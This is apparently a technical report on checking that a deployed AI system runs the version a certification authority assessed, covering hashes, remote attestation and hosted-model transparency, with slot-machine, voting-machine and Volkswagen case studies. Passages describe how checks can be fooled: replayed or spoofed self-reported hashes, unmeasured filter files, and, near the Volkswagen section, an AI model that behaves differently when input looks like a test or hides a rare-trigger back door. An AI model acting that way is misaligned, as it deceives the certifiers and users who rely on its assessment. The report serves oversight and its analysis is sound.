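# Verifying that a deployed AI system runs the assessed kernel

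## What is assessed, what can change, and what attestation reports

A certification authority assesses one version of an AI system, made up of particular files and settings on a particular date. If that version passes, the authority issues a certificate, and people who took no part in the assessment rely on it. But those people use whatever the operator later runs on its own computers, which could be a quite different system under the same name. A buyer who doubts a certified smoke alarm can take it to a laboratory, whereas a user of a hosted AI system only exchanges text with it over a network.

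*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), a proposal for holding AI systems to standards of truthfulness, briefly discusses this problem in relation to certification. Evaluators need a way to know that a developer deployed the same system it shared with them for certification, and users need a way to tell whether the remote system they are using is certified. Evans and colleagues knew of no general solution that doesn't assume some part of the remote hardware or software is trustworthy. They suggested that a trusted third party could run the code on its own hardware and vouch for it. Alternatively, the certifying authority could accept imperfect monitoring, perhaps through occasional audits, and heavily penalize any developer it caught deploying the wrong system, starting by revoking the certificate.

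Users could still confirm that a given company runs the system, that the company claims a certificate for it, that a known body certified one of the company's systems, and that no body has ever revoked any of the company's certificates. These are all facts about the company and its record. Evidence about the software is harder to get, and the first step is to specify which software matters.

### The kernel

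In this report, the kernel of an AI system is the set of components on which its certificate depends. It may include the model weights (the numbers that training produces), the inference code that runs them, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the safety filters, or a separate enforcement program that blocks certain actions regardless of the model's output. It usually excludes details such as the colour of the web page. "Kernel" has no settled meaning in AI certification, and its older meaning in computer security is narrower.

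That older meaning goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel assumed that some of them would be malicious. It proposed a single mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program. Nobody must be able to tamper with it, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. The panel called the software part of this mechanism the security kernel.

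A system must always invoke the check. Anderson reasoned that if it suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must be just as tamper-proof and testable, a consequence that matters for AI. The panel applied this reasoning to a Honeywell computer of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The whole operating system, some 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, therefore counted as part of the security mechanism, and it was far too big to analyse.

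An AI kernel can meet the first two demands but will often fail the third, because a model with billions of weights is too large to analyse completely and its assessors test only a sample of its behaviour. "Kernel" in the broad sense therefore means what must stay the same for the certificate to remain meaningful, and does not imply that anyone has analysed it completely.

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the security design could also deliver safety. He concluded that a kernel can rigorously rule out "certain faults of commission", where a system does something it should not, but not faults of omission, where it fails to do something it should. This is because a kernel influences the software above it mainly by limiting the operations available to it. If the kernel provides no way to do something, and no other way exists, the software above it cannot do it. The kernel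 has no comparable control over whether that software does its job.

Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, restated the argument as two conditions and built an example. Take a safety rule P, such as "of two conflicting directions, at least one always has a red light". First, the kernel must control every variable that P mentions. Second, no sequence of operations may break the rule, whether the operations come from inside the kernel or outside it:

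for every α in op\*, P(α) holds

where op\* is the set of all possible sequences of operations. Both conditions bite. A short circuit can light two conflicting greens even though the software issued correct commands, because the wiring lies outside the kernel's control, and for that reason traffic lights also contain a separate hardware monitor.

The example also shows why settings belong in the kernel. An engineer may specify, for one direction, four seconds of yellow and then two seconds of red before conflicting traffic gets a green. Ammann's kernel is configured with those figures and blocks a change after five seconds. The hardware monitor checks only a general minimum of 2.6 seconds and allows the same change. If the kernel's configuration had looser figures, it would allow the change too, even with the same code. Certifying the code without the figures would therefore establish little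 about which changes the kernel blocks.

The same argument favours modest claims in AI certificates. Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company, and a small enforcement program refuses any payment above a limit. If every payment has to pass through that program, the limit holds however badly the model behaves, and the authority can certify it without knowing much about the model. No such program can guarantee that the agent orders the right supplies. A certificate of good performance, such as accurate diagnoses, depends on the weights and nearly everything around them, so much more has to stay unchanged for the certificate to remain valid.

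### How a deployment departs from the assessed version

The crudest way for a deployed system to depart from the assessed one is to run a different model under the old name, which does happen with hosted services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) presents a checking scheme for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. One of the threats it lists is a wrong model version or scoring rubric. That entry covers both misconfiguration and deliberate substitution, which look alike from outside.

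Altered weights are harder to notice, because fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can change a model's conduct in one area and leave the rest largely unchanged. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) warns that attackers may change weights slightly while the model still appears to work, and proposes a cryptographic link from each derived model back to its predecessor. Such a link shows which model the derived one came from, but only more testing can show whether the predecessor's assessment still holds for it.

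Operators also store weights at lower numerical precision (quantization) to save memory and money. The quantized model may, unexpectedly, be the one audited rather than the one deployed. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety tests inside protected hardware, includes a protocol that audits a smaller quantized model while the provider deploys the full one. The protected hardware publishes signed evidence of the connection between the two in a transparency log (a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed). The substitution is therefore disclosed, but the audit results apply to the full model only to the extent that the quantized model behaves like it.

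An operator can also leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case outside AI, a gateway that passes email from a restricted network to an open one through four programs, which take messages in, rewrite them, filter them and send them out. An adversary could edit the configuration file so that the filter applies an unauthorized policy, replace one of the programs, or insert messages into a later stage of the pipeline so that they bypass the filter. In an AI service the equivalents are an edited system prompt or filter list, a replaced filter program, and a deployment that leaves the filter out.

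That last case is a partial version, and so is a deployment that applies the whole kernel to some requests and not to others. An operator might send overflow traffic to a cheaper model at busy hours, or run the output filter on its website but not on its interface for developers. Every assessed file could be present and intact on the servers an inspector visits, but coverage, the share of real requests that the verified components handle, would be lower. Such a deployment fails Anderson's "always invoked" requirement, and this is probably the departure that file inspection is worst at catching.

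Many departures from the assessed version are honest. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security specifications, assumes in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that most software will always contain bugs, so the only workable policy is to ship, find the faults, fix them and confirm the fix. Leaving a security hole open to keep running the certified version would not serve the public. No technical check can distinguish a patch from a fraud, since both differ from the assessed version, so the distinction depends on what the operator tells people. Silent substitution means running something else under the same name without telling those who rely on it. An operator doing honest maintenance announces the change and submits it to the authority, which decides whether it needs a fresh assessment. Laws differ on which changes require one.

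So a mismatch is a reason to investigate, and an authority that treated every mismatch as proof of cheating would soon be ignored. A match can also mislead, and that error is easier to overlook. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation of an open-source checking tool, describes attackers who replace a machine's start-up program with an old, vulnerable version that still carries a valid signature from an approved vendor. Similarly, an operator could roll back to a version that the authority once assessed but has since found inadequate. The authority therefore has to remove old versions from its list as well as add new ones.

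### From a hash to an attestation report

To compare versions, the authority needs a compact way to identify a file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, and in practice nobody can construct a different file that matches it. The authority can therefore identify hundreds of gigabytes of weights by a string of 64 characters. However, a hash doesn't show how much two files differ. Flipping one bit changes the value as completely as swapping the model, so a lower-precision copy fails the comparison even if it behaves almost identically.

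A digital signature identifies the source of a message. The holder of a private key signs the message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed exactly those bytes. An operator could sign the statement "we are running the assessed version", but the signature would prove only that the operator said so. Evans and colleagues considered a related use, in which a company signs its AI system's statements so that users know whose system they are dealing with. For evidence about the software, the signature has to come from something the operator cannot control, and the usual candidate is a key inside the hardware.

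The hardware then needs an accurate record of the software to sign. In measured boot, each piece of software that starts on a machine hashes the next piece before handing over control. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a device whose read-only start-up code measures the bootloader, which in turn measures the operating system kernel (the core of the operating system, not the assessed kernel). The chain can continue to an application, and for an AI service it also has to include the weights, the prompt and the filters.

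Many machines keep the running result in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component in or beside the processor. As Thomas and colleagues describe it, software can change the relevant register in only one way short of a restart, which is to extend it:

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

Each register value depends on all the earlier ones, so the final value fixes the entries and their order, and no later program can remove an entry. The TPM signs the register's value on request, using a key that never leaves the TPM.

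Keylime distinguishes the environment that measures from the environment that certifies. The TPM certifies that it received certain entries but cannot check that they describe what happened, so firmware that records false entries will get a valid signature on them. Trust in the chain therefore has to begin with the first code to run, and something outside the chain has to justify that trust. A log entry for a file records a measurement made when some program opened the file, so it does not prove what the file contains now.

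A trusted execution environment (TEE) serves the same purpose with a smaller boundary. Processors with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX can start a virtual machine in memory that the operator's other software cannot read, and can sign a record of the image that the virtual machine started from. This prevents much outside interference but does not fix weaknesses in the software inside the TEE. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux inside a TEE is as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else.

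Remote attestation is the procedure for sending such evidence to someone far away. Birkholz and colleagues define its standard terms. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* appraises the evidence. The *relying party* uses the verdict to decide, for example, whether to send a medical record. An *endorser*, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign securely, and a *reference value provider* supplies the measurements that count as acceptable. One organization may hold several roles.

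In certification, the operator's server is the attester, the chip maker is the endorser, and the public is the relying party. The certification authority is the natural one to provide reference values, since only it knows exactly what it assessed, and it may also act as the verifier. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, from the internet standards body IETF, include a common format for reference values, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which was at version 10 in March 2026.

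Remote attestation assumes a trusted part, namely the chip and the company that made it, which bears on the condition that Evans and colleagues attached to any solution. The assumption is harder to justify where the operator also supplies that part. Keylime notes that most cloud providers offer a software TPM, and that a customer typically has only the provider's word that it behaves as specified. For hosted AI, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) concedes that attestation gives no protection against a provider that controls the attestation infrastructure from end to end.

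### A worked example

Suppose a system's kernel consists of four files: weights, inference code, system prompt and filter list. After finishing its assessment, the authority hashes each file. It then combines the four hashes using the extend rule above, in the order the machine will load the files. The authority records the final value as its reference value. In this example, that is e61b, which is invented and shortened from 64 characters to four.

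Some weeks later it wants to check a running server. It picks a random number that it has never used before, 4417, and sends it. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the hardware's reply as

σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce)

where the nonce is the random number and the signing key is one that the hardware protects. In the example the reply contains e61b, 4417 and a signature over both. Following the procedure in Bicakci, the authority checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker's certificate, that the measurement equals the reference value, and that the random number is the one it just sent. All three hold, and the server passes.

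Now suppose the operator deletes one line from the filter list. The hash of that file changes, so the final value changes too, say to 2f80, and the comparison fails. The authority can tell from 2f80 only that something changed. If the server also sends its log of individual hashes, the authority can recompute the chain, confirm that the result is 2f80, and see that the filter list changed, but not which line was deleted or why.

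Attestation cannot detect a change to the filter list if the server does not measure that list. Suppose the server measures only the weights, code and prompt, and the program reads the filter list from an ordinary disk after start-up. The reference value for the three measured files is, say, c05d. If the operator deletes the same line from the filter list, the server still reports c05d, which matches the reference value.

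| What the operator does | Files the server measures | What the report contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the assessed files | All four | e61b, number 4417 | Pass |
| Deletes a line from the filter list | All four | 2f80, number 4417 | Fail: wrong measurement |
| Deletes the same line | Weights, code and prompt only | c05d, number 4417 | Pass, with an altered filter |
| Sends a copy of last month's report | All four | e61b, last month's number | Fail: wrong random number |

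The signature is valid in every row, but in the third, whoever drew up the list of measured files left one out. Checking reports cannot reveal this omission, so the authority has to compare the list with its own account of the kernel before it relies on any match. To prevent such omissions, Bicakci's design puts the model, the rubric, the prompt and the runtime into one manifest. Alternatively, measured code can check each remaining file as it loads and refuse a wrong one, which Thomas and colleagues do with a standard Linux feature. Their first design maxim is to arrange the system so that the properties of interest depend only on limited, predictable, measurable parts. An AI service that fetches its filter settings over the network while running falls far short of this maxim.

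The random number proves that the hardware signed the report after the authority chose the number, but not that the measurement is equally recent. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may have generated its values long before signing them, for instance at start-up, and that its state may change immediately after it signs. For example, a server that started in January can produce a fresh signature in June over a measurement from January.

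Even a flawless pass shows only that the system is running the assessed kernel. Bicakci states that attestation does not show that an evaluation was fair or scientifically correct. The Trusted Computing Group similarly notes that when operators publish hashes of their software, a hash is meaningful only if it is tied to something real, such as an audit. In certification, the authority's assessment is meant to be that audit, so the hash e61b is only as meaningful as that assessment. Someone must also act on failures because, as the same article observes, a verifier has no effect on security if nobody looks at its results.

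### Three claims

Discussions of verification often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The first claim is that *this file is the assessed file*. Anyone who has the file and the reference value can check this by hashing the file and comparing the result. This works well for a model whose weights anyone can download. For a hosted model, an outsider has no file to hash, and even if an inspector finds the right file on the operator's disk, that doesn't show that any machine uses it.

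The second is that *this machine loaded it*. The worked example established this for one server and the files on its list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the version most relevant to certification, in which a TEE hashes the weights and inference code when evaluators test the model, and the hash at deployment must match. In June 2025, it estimated that this version was one to four years away. It considered the method very close to production-ready but raised doubts over whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

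The third is that *this answer came from it*. Users care about this one most, and it does not follow from the second, because an operator could use one compliant server to answer the authority's challenges and another to serve the public. More generally, Birkholz and colleagues require evidence to be securely tied to the environment it describes, so that a verifier cannot be tricked into accepting claims from a different, more trustworthy one.

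To close that gap, the evidence has to cover each answer. One method is to create a signing key inside the TEE and include its public half in the attestation report, which ties the key to the measured software. The software then signs each answer with the private half, and a user who holds the report can check the signature. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* describes such an arrangement, in which an auditor can verify that a particular configuration produced a signed response without seeing the weights. It adds that commercial use would need a key-management infrastructure that AI systems did not have as of May 2026. Duddu and He use separate attestations for the model that a machine loaded and for the output it produced. *Attestable Audits* goes further and links the model, its audit result, the user's prompt and the response in one record. For treaties between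 states, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that AI chips themselves could sign certificates that a given model produced a given output from given inputs.

Proof for one answer covers only that answer. An operator could sign everything it sends to inspectors while sending ordinary users unsigned text from another model, and every signature would still be valid. Users are protected only if their own software rejects every answer that lacks a valid signature.

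## Slot machines, voting machines and diesel cars: how regulators check software in the field

Regulators of gambling machines, voting machines and cars faced this problem long before anyone certified an AI system. In each field, an authority examines a sample, and the public then uses thousands of other units in places the authority does not run. The checks are most developed for slot machines, probably because altering one is directly profitable. Nevada publishes its rules in detail and had 149,367 slot machines in June 2025, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Board Informational Report* (2026).

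### How Nevada approves a program

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) first settles which software counts. It defines a "control program" as software that affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss. This includes the software that generates random numbers, turns them into a game outcome, pays wins, keeps the accounts and verifies the other software. It excludes graphics, sound and animation unless a player needs them to understand the game. The control program is in effect a kernel defined by law. A manufacturer needs new approval to change it, but not to redraw a cartoon on the screen.

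Before the state examines a new machine, the manufacturer takes it to an independent testing laboratory, which reviews the source code and tests the finished software. The laboratory must attest that the source code it reviewed produces software "materially identical" to the production software it tested. It also describes the configuration it tested and reports the SHA-1 hash of every applicable file as the file would appear after installation. Later checks use these hashes as reference values.

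The Board's engineers then review the submission. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) set the fee at $200 an hour, with a deposit of at least $13,000 for a new device. The Board's chair can order a trial in a casino, normally for up to 180 days. The manufacturer must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that the Board's written explanation of how the machine works is correct, so the state has someone to prosecute if it is false.

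After approval, only a licensed manufacturer with written permission may modify the machine, and the casino may not alter its operation at all. In an emergency, the chair can orally approve a change needed to stop cheating or a malfunction, and the manufacturer then has 15 days to file the paperwork. An AI certification authority would need a similar exception for security patches. Anyone who operates a machine with an unapproved significant modification faces disciplinary action under *NRS 463.305* (Justia's 2020 copy of the state statute). If the Board revokes an approval, it can order the machine removed from the premises.

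### Checks on the casino floor

In the older kind of inspection, the inspector powers down the machine, removes its storage medium and hashes the contents on separate equipment. *GAT* (Toms, 2023), a white paper from the testing company GLI, lists the drawbacks: the machine earns nothing during the inspection, handling can damage the medium, and the machine may not restart cleanly. The newer method uses the Game Authentication Terminal (GAT), a protocol from an industry standards body. The inspector connects a laptop by cable and tells the machine to hash its own programs. Because each machine does its own hashing, the inspector can start the process on a whole row and come back for the results.

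Nevada requires machines to support this and also to check themselves. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) requires a machine to authenticate its control programs whenever it powers up, resets a game or detects an open door. The machine must not run an invalid program. It must also search its writable storage for programs that should not be there, so that either an added or a changed file causes a failure.

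A hacked machine could simply report the right hash. Toms raises this objection and answers that the hashing code is part of the software, which somebody verified externally before installing it. That reply assumes nobody has changed the software since, which is what the inspector is there to check. A rigged machine could keep an untouched copy of the approved program and hash that instead. It could also do without the copy and store the correct hash, which is the same at every visit if the inspector uses a standard seed, a starting value mixed into the calculation. Toms mentions that few jurisdictions ask for a non-standard seed.

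Nevada's standards also require HMAC-SHA-1, a version of the hash that mixes in a key. If the inspector picks a new key each time, a machine can't pass by replaying a stored answer, much as a fresh random number prevents replay in remote attestation. The machine could still pass by computing the hash from a spare copy of the approved software.

Toms argues more convincingly that inspectors can still pull the storage medium and hash it on their own equipment whenever they like. He describes GAT as a complement to that method and warns that it does not count as third-party verification. Missouri's rule, *Mo. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 45-5.192*, requires the machine both to authenticate itself on demand within 20 minutes and to allow approved third-party tools.

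The choice of SHA-1 is a weakness, but a less serious one than it looks. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Their attack requires control of both files, so a thief could not use it to match a program the laboratory has already hashed. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare a harmless program for the laboratory and a harmful one with the same hash for the casino. Hashing with a key chosen at the time of the inspection would almost certainly reveal the substitution.

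The Nevada Gaming Control Board's Technology Division has six engineers, four auditors and five technicians. They review about 2,000 new and modified products a year and inspect every licensed location at least once every three years. To check every slot machine on that cycle, they would have to inspect nearly 50,000 a year.

Thieves can alter a machine's software between inspections. Dennis Nikrasch, a locksmith, broke into slot machines while hired "blockers" stood in front of the surveillance cameras, and loaded code that produced a winning spin. The Las Vegas Review-Journal puts his suspected takings at $16 million over 22 years, and reports that agents later found no trace of a change. An inspector arriving the next day would presumably have passed the machine. In another Nevada case, someone altered electronic bingo software after it had left the manufacturer. The Las Vegas Sun reported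 that regulators learned of it because a licensee noticed abnormal play.

More frequent checks catch a lasting change sooner. Ontario's regulator, the AGCO, requires that a casino's slot monitoring system be able to authenticate all critical software remotely, with no inspector present. But this method relies entirely on machines reporting their own hashes.

### Ronald Harris and the inspectors' laptops

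In the early 1990s Ronald Dale Harris was one of five people who reviewed electronic games for the Nevada regulator, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*. The regulator's field agents used laptops to check slot machines, and Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops that installed a cheat on any machine an agent connected. The machine would then pay a jackpot to anyone who bet a particular sequence of coins. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* reports that prosecutors used the tax forms of Harris and three companions to trace at least $42,000 in rigged jackpots, but conceded that nobody knew the real total.

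So the inspections spread the cheat, and a machine the state had not inspected was safer from Harris than one it had just examined. Comparing hashes more often with the same laptops would have made things worse. A laptop under Harris's control could also have displayed a match regardless of what the machine contained.

The laptop could write to a machine it only needed to read, and one insider could change what it did without a colleague noticing. Both faults have fairly ordinary remedies. The connection can be read-only, a second person can build the checking tool from source and confirm its hash, and a different tool, written by different people, can repeat a sample of the checks. An AI certification authority that asks to install a monitoring program on an operator's servers should expect the operator to raise the Harris case, which would be a reasonable objection. The authority's list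 of reference values needs the same protection, since anyone who can add a hash to it can make an unassessed version pass.

Harris had a second scheme that involved no tampering. Manufacturers had to give the regulator their source code, and by late 1994 he knew enough to predict the results of some electronic games. He and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in under five minutes. In January 1995 McNeal won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City. Casino officials became suspicious because he wanted cash and had no identification. Police went with him to his hotel room and found Harris there with a portable computer. The keno program was presumably the approved one, so a hash check would have passed it.

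This second scheme shows that assessment itself creates a risk. To examine a system thoroughly, the assessor has to hold its secrets, which for an AI system may include the weights or the exact rules of a safety filter. Someone who knows those rules can look for inputs that get past the filter, even while the deployed system remains exactly as certified.

The Las Vegas Sun's *Ex Control Board lab boss open up file of Del Papa* (1999) credits Rex Carlson, who managed the Board's laboratory, with uncovering the slot rigging. The state attorney general's office later also investigated Carlson and other laboratory staff but filed no charges. A Nevada judge sentenced Harris to seven years in prison, and the Board changed its internal controls.

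### Voting machines: the trusted build and the missing file

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems through accredited test laboratories. To ensure that the finished program matches the source code, its certification manual requires a "trusted build", in which the laboratory rather than the vendor compiles the software. The laboratory wipes a computer, installs the compiler and other tools, and hashes that environment. It then confirms that the source files are the ones it reviewed, loads and compiles them, and hashes the result. The laboratory records each step, so a third party can trace the finished program back to the reviewed code. Nevada instead accepts the gaming laboratory's statement that the source code and the program correspond.

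The vendor must give election officials a way to hash the software on their own equipment and compare the result with reference values from the trusted build. The EAC has far less authority than a Nevada gaming agent. States take part in federal certification voluntarily unless their own laws require it, and the EAC examines equipment in the field only at the invitation or with the permission of the state or local election authority.

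In 2020 Brian Mechler, an examiner for the Texas Secretary of State, reported problems with the checking procedure of Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest US voting machine vendor. The vendor's staff had been running the check on customers' equipment, although election officials were supposed to do it themselves. The comparison script could also report a match when a file was missing.

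Neither problem is evidence that anyone altered a voting machine. But when a vendor checks its own product with its own script, an official has little more to rely on than the vendor's word. The missing-file fault is easy to introduce by accident. If the approved version consists of files A, B and C, and a machine has only A and B, a script that hashes only the files it finds will detect no mismatch and pass the machine. A sound script checks that every file on the approved list is present with the right hash, then rejects any extra files.

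If C were an AI system's safety filter, the faulty script would accept a partial version. The chained measurement used in remote attestation avoids this mistake if the reference value covers the filter.

### Volkswagen: the right software, behaving differently

All the checks so far test whether the software in the field is the software that the authority approved. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of a fraud that such a check could not have caught. About 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since 2008 contained software that recognised an official emissions test by monitoring the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In the laboratory a car follows a published speed schedule on rollers while its steering wheel stays still, which rarely happens on the road.

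When the readings matched an emissions test, the software ran the emission controls in full. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration" that made them less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. The EPA later added cars with larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit, bringing its count to about 590,000 cars.

If the EPA had kept a hash of the engine software in the car that Volkswagen submitted, and had checked every car on the road against it, all the cars could have passed, because the cheating code was part of the approved program. Reading the source code might have revealed it. The EPA's legal case rested on Volkswagen's failure to disclose the switching software in its applications, which meant that the cars it sold were not the cars it had described.

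Code review also misses errors that nobody is hiding. An article on the website of the NIGC, the US regulator of tribal casinos, describes errors in a video poker program released in 2002. Laboratory testing and source code review missed them, and they spread to 99 programs on thousands of machines. As far as anyone knows, they went undetected until April 2009, when a player was using one of the machines. A hash check on any of those machines would have correctly confirmed that it contained the approved program, because the errors were already in the program when it was approved.

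Measurements under real driving conditions exposed Volkswagen. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical causes and recalled the cars, but Californian regulators retested them and still found high emissions. The company admitted to the software in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

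An AI model can also behave differently when its input looks like a test, and training could produce this difference without anyone intending it. The certificate would then accurately describe how the model behaves in tests but not how it behaves in use, even though every hash matched. The remedy is to collect evidence from ordinary use, or from tests that the system cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

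According to the Nevada Gaming Control Board, a slot machine that involves skill must calculate its actual payback after every 10,000 games on a given paytable and compare it with the theoretical figure. If the two differ by more than 4 percent three times in a row, the machine must stop. This would catch a program that consistently paid out too much or too little, but it would probably miss rigging like Harris's. One rigged jackpot of $4,500 in 10,000 one-dollar games raises the payback for that batch by 45 percentage points, but the machine keeps running because the next two batches look normal. A behavioural check like this detects lasting shifts in an average much better than it detects a rare response to a secret trigger, which is what someone hiding a back door in an AI model would want.

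### What these checks depend on

Nevada's field checks work as well as they do because a slot machine's control program may go unchanged for years. Each revision passes through a laboratory and a state office that together can handle a few thousand products a year. But the operator of an AI service may edit the system prompt or the filter list several times a week. An authority that reviewed each edit at Nevada's pace would fall behind or discourage the operator from fixing faults. It could avoid this by certifying only a small, stable part of the system and making a correspondingly narrower claim.

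Physical access matters just as much. A gambler sits in front of the machine that decides the bet, and an inspector can identify that machine by its serial number and open it. An AI operator may run copies of a model on thousands of servers in several countries and start or stop them as demand changes. An inspector who removed a drive from one server would not learn which server had answered a particular user.

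The third condition is a legal right of access. Nevada's statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets gaming agents inspect any premises where gaming takes place or where companies make or sell gaming equipment. It also lets them seize equipment on the spot and remove it for examination. A private body that certifies AI systems has only the access its contract provides, and the operator may rent its servers from a company that is not a party to that contract.

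Regulators can still inspect software that runs on a remote server, and Nevada also regulates slot machines that depend on a central server. The server must validate its control programs at least once every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days. Administrator access requires two people, and the log must record who changed a control program and why. For online gambling, the Nevada Gaming Control Board requires the core servers to be in Nevada, where its agents can reach them, unless the chair permits otherwise.

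This arrangement works less well when a casino uses cloud computing. Accountants reviewing a casino use the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *CPA MICS Compliance Checklist* to check whether the casino has documented the name of any cloud provider it uses for gaming and the services it buys. But knowing the provider's name does not let the Board open the provider's machines. The daily validation also still relies on a server reporting on itself to the people who run it. Nevada can tolerate that because its agents may turn up unannounced and take the server away, which most certifiers of a cloud AI service could not threaten to do.

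## Hosted AI models: what outsiders could verify in 2026

Someone who doubts a hosted AI model has much less to work with than a Nevada gaming agent. They can see the model's name, its answers, some metadata returned with each answer, and the documents the provider publishes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that, for all nine, this information was not enough to connect a published safety evaluation with the model people are using.

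### The Silent Updates scorecard

The nine companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Each offers an API, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven hosting firms, which run models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. An undisclosed change to a safety filter counts even if the weights stay the same, so the definition covers most of what a kernel may contain.

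They wrote 29 questions, plus four for hosting firms only, and set the scoring rules before they began scoring. The questions included whether a customer can pin an exact version that will not change without notice, and whether the changelog mentions changes to refusals or safety filters. One rater answered them from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a quoted passage for every score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have disagreed.

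That weakness matters for the ranking, which ran from 8 points out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. (Meta's API was also behind a waiting list for part of the study.) It matters less for the main result, which is a zero, because a single counterexample would have overturned it, and the researchers looked for one in documentation, archived pages and the appendices of safety reports.

| What an outsider could find | Providers, out of nine |
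|---|---|
| Model names that carry a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| A documented way to pin one version | 5 |
| Terms of service that leave room for benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the pinned version it evaluated | 1 |
| A way to link an answer to the evaluated version | 0 |
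| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish a good deal about the results. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, is forty pages long. It describes systems called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not specify which dated version produced its figures. A reader could probably guess the right version but could not confirm it.

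Anthropic came closest. It states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and its API has a fixed name for that snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall gave only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some with the safeguards removed. Taking the maximum is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but it means some scores in the report come from models that customers cannot call.

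Even a perfect report would not prove that the deployed system is the one it describes. The provider supplies any model name attached to an answer, and no company in the sample offered the public a way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the answer were the ones in the report.

The zero reflects only public evidence. Any of the nine may keep excellent internal records and may show them to an auditor under contract. Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct, and they found no case in which a provider served something other than what it had evaluated. A certification authority could negotiate for access that the public lacks, but anyone relying on its certificate would then have to trust the authority's word as well as the provider's.

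Terms of service may restrict outsiders who try to fill the gap with their own tests. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking outright, although Cohere had the highest percentage score for transparency once the researchers left out questions that did not apply to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses against building competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall read as broad enough to discourage benchmarking. That reading is debatable for academics and regulators, who have no competing product. Still, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

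### One name, several systems

Some changes to models that keep the same name are public. DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases in nineteen months under the name "deepseek-chat". Even with these notes, an undated safety finding about "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of the ten.

The same model name can also mean different things at different companies. Azure OpenAI applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so Azure can block a GPT-5 request that OpenAI's API would answer. Together AI serves the open model gpt-oss-120b at a stated numerical precision, while Groq serves it without disclosing the precision. Groq may well use the same precision, but customers cannot tell, so anyone who applies an evaluation from one host to the other has to assume that it does.

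Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until September, 143 days later. An authority that withdrew a certificate when the developer retired a model would need to know who else was still serving it.

Replicate does better than the other hosts at versioning. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the one they tested.

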